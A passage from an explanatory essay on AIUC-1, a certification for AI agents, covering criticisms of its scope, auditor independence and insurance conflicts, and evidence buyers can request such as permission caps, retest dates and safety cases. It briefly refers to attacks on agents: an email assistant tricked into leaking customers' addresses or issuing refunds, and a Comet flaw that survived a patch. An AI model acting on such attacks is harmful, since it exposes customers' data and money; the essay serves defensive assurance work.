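In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that the AIUC-1 standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the maker decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. This is one of three structural problems he raises, and he advises buyers to check that the audit covered the version they will use.

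Zeltser's second concern is that makers choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. He thinks this conflict of interest, which exists in any audit the maker pays for, could affect how closely auditors examine the evidence.

Zeltser considers the third problem the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

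AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. They have a point, since a rating agency didn't have to pay when a bond it rated failed. But Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It earns commissions on policies issued by a partner, which pays the claims, though some of the commissions may depend on losses. AIUC would therefore lose less from a bad certificate than an insurer that pays claims from its own capital.

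AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related proposal to require liability insurance for AI developers generally, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assess risk. An insurer could still accept a weak product and charge a higher premium. The insurer would have good reason to measure the time to a first critical finding accurately, but no obvious reason to publish it.

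The criticism about scope has a partial answer. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to AIUC's consortium, notes that the requirements depend on what an agent can do, so one that runs code faces different requirements from one that only writes text. This limits which requirements a maker can avoid after submitting an agent, but the maker still chooses which agent to submit.

Zeltser also objected that the standard rested on AIUC's own authority. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the AICPA, an American accountants' organisation, announced a joint certification in October 2026. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used examination of how companies protect data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). An established partner may add outside authority, but doesn't by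 itself separate the tester from the seller of insurance.

AIUC acknowledges some of these limits in its filing. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few providers or testing methods can create shared false confidence. It also says that a certificate for a provider doesn't show that a particular customer has set up the agent safely.

The quarterly tests could produce a good series of times if AIUC logged its effort. Zeltser says the certificate currently reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly test.

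### Other evidence a buyer could request

Limits on an agent's permissions can be more useful than any discovery time, because they restrict the damage from attacks nobody has found yet. If the email assistant can refund at most $50 per order and 20 orders a day, an attacker can take no more than $1,000 a day through refunds, however long the attack took to find. AIUC-1 calls for caps of this kind.

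A buyer can test a cap in an afternoon by trying to exceed it, and the cap doesn't weaken as attackers get better models. But software outside the model has to enforce the cap, and that software can have flaws. A refund cap also wouldn't have stopped the assistant from leaking addresses. Limiting which customers' records the assistant can open would have prevented that, but it would also make the assistant less helpful to someone writing from a new address.

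For each serious flaw, a buyer who asks about repair times should get the dates of the report, the repair and a successful retest. Without the retest date, Perplexity's first patch for the flaw Brave found in Comet would count as a two-day repair, although the attack still worked almost a month later.

Repeat findings show whether the maker is repairing the causes of flaws or only the examples that testers reported. Suppose a year of quarterly tests finds ten serious flaws in an agent, and six are variants of flaws the maker had already repaired. Those six would be worrying even if each took the testers weeks to find. The auditor should decide what counts as a variant, since the maker could hide repeats by describing each one differently.

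A buyer could also ask for a safety case, which is a written argument that sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. The email assistant's maker might claim that no email can reveal another customer's data, because software outside the model blocks access to every record except the sender's. The buyer can then check that software directly and see which changes would invalidate the argument.

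In such an argument, the time to a first critical finding is evidence of how hard someone tried to refute it. A maker can write a convincing case that rests on a false assumption, such as that two customers never share an email address. Testers who attack the product for 210 person-hours may find the mistake even if every reader of the document missed it.
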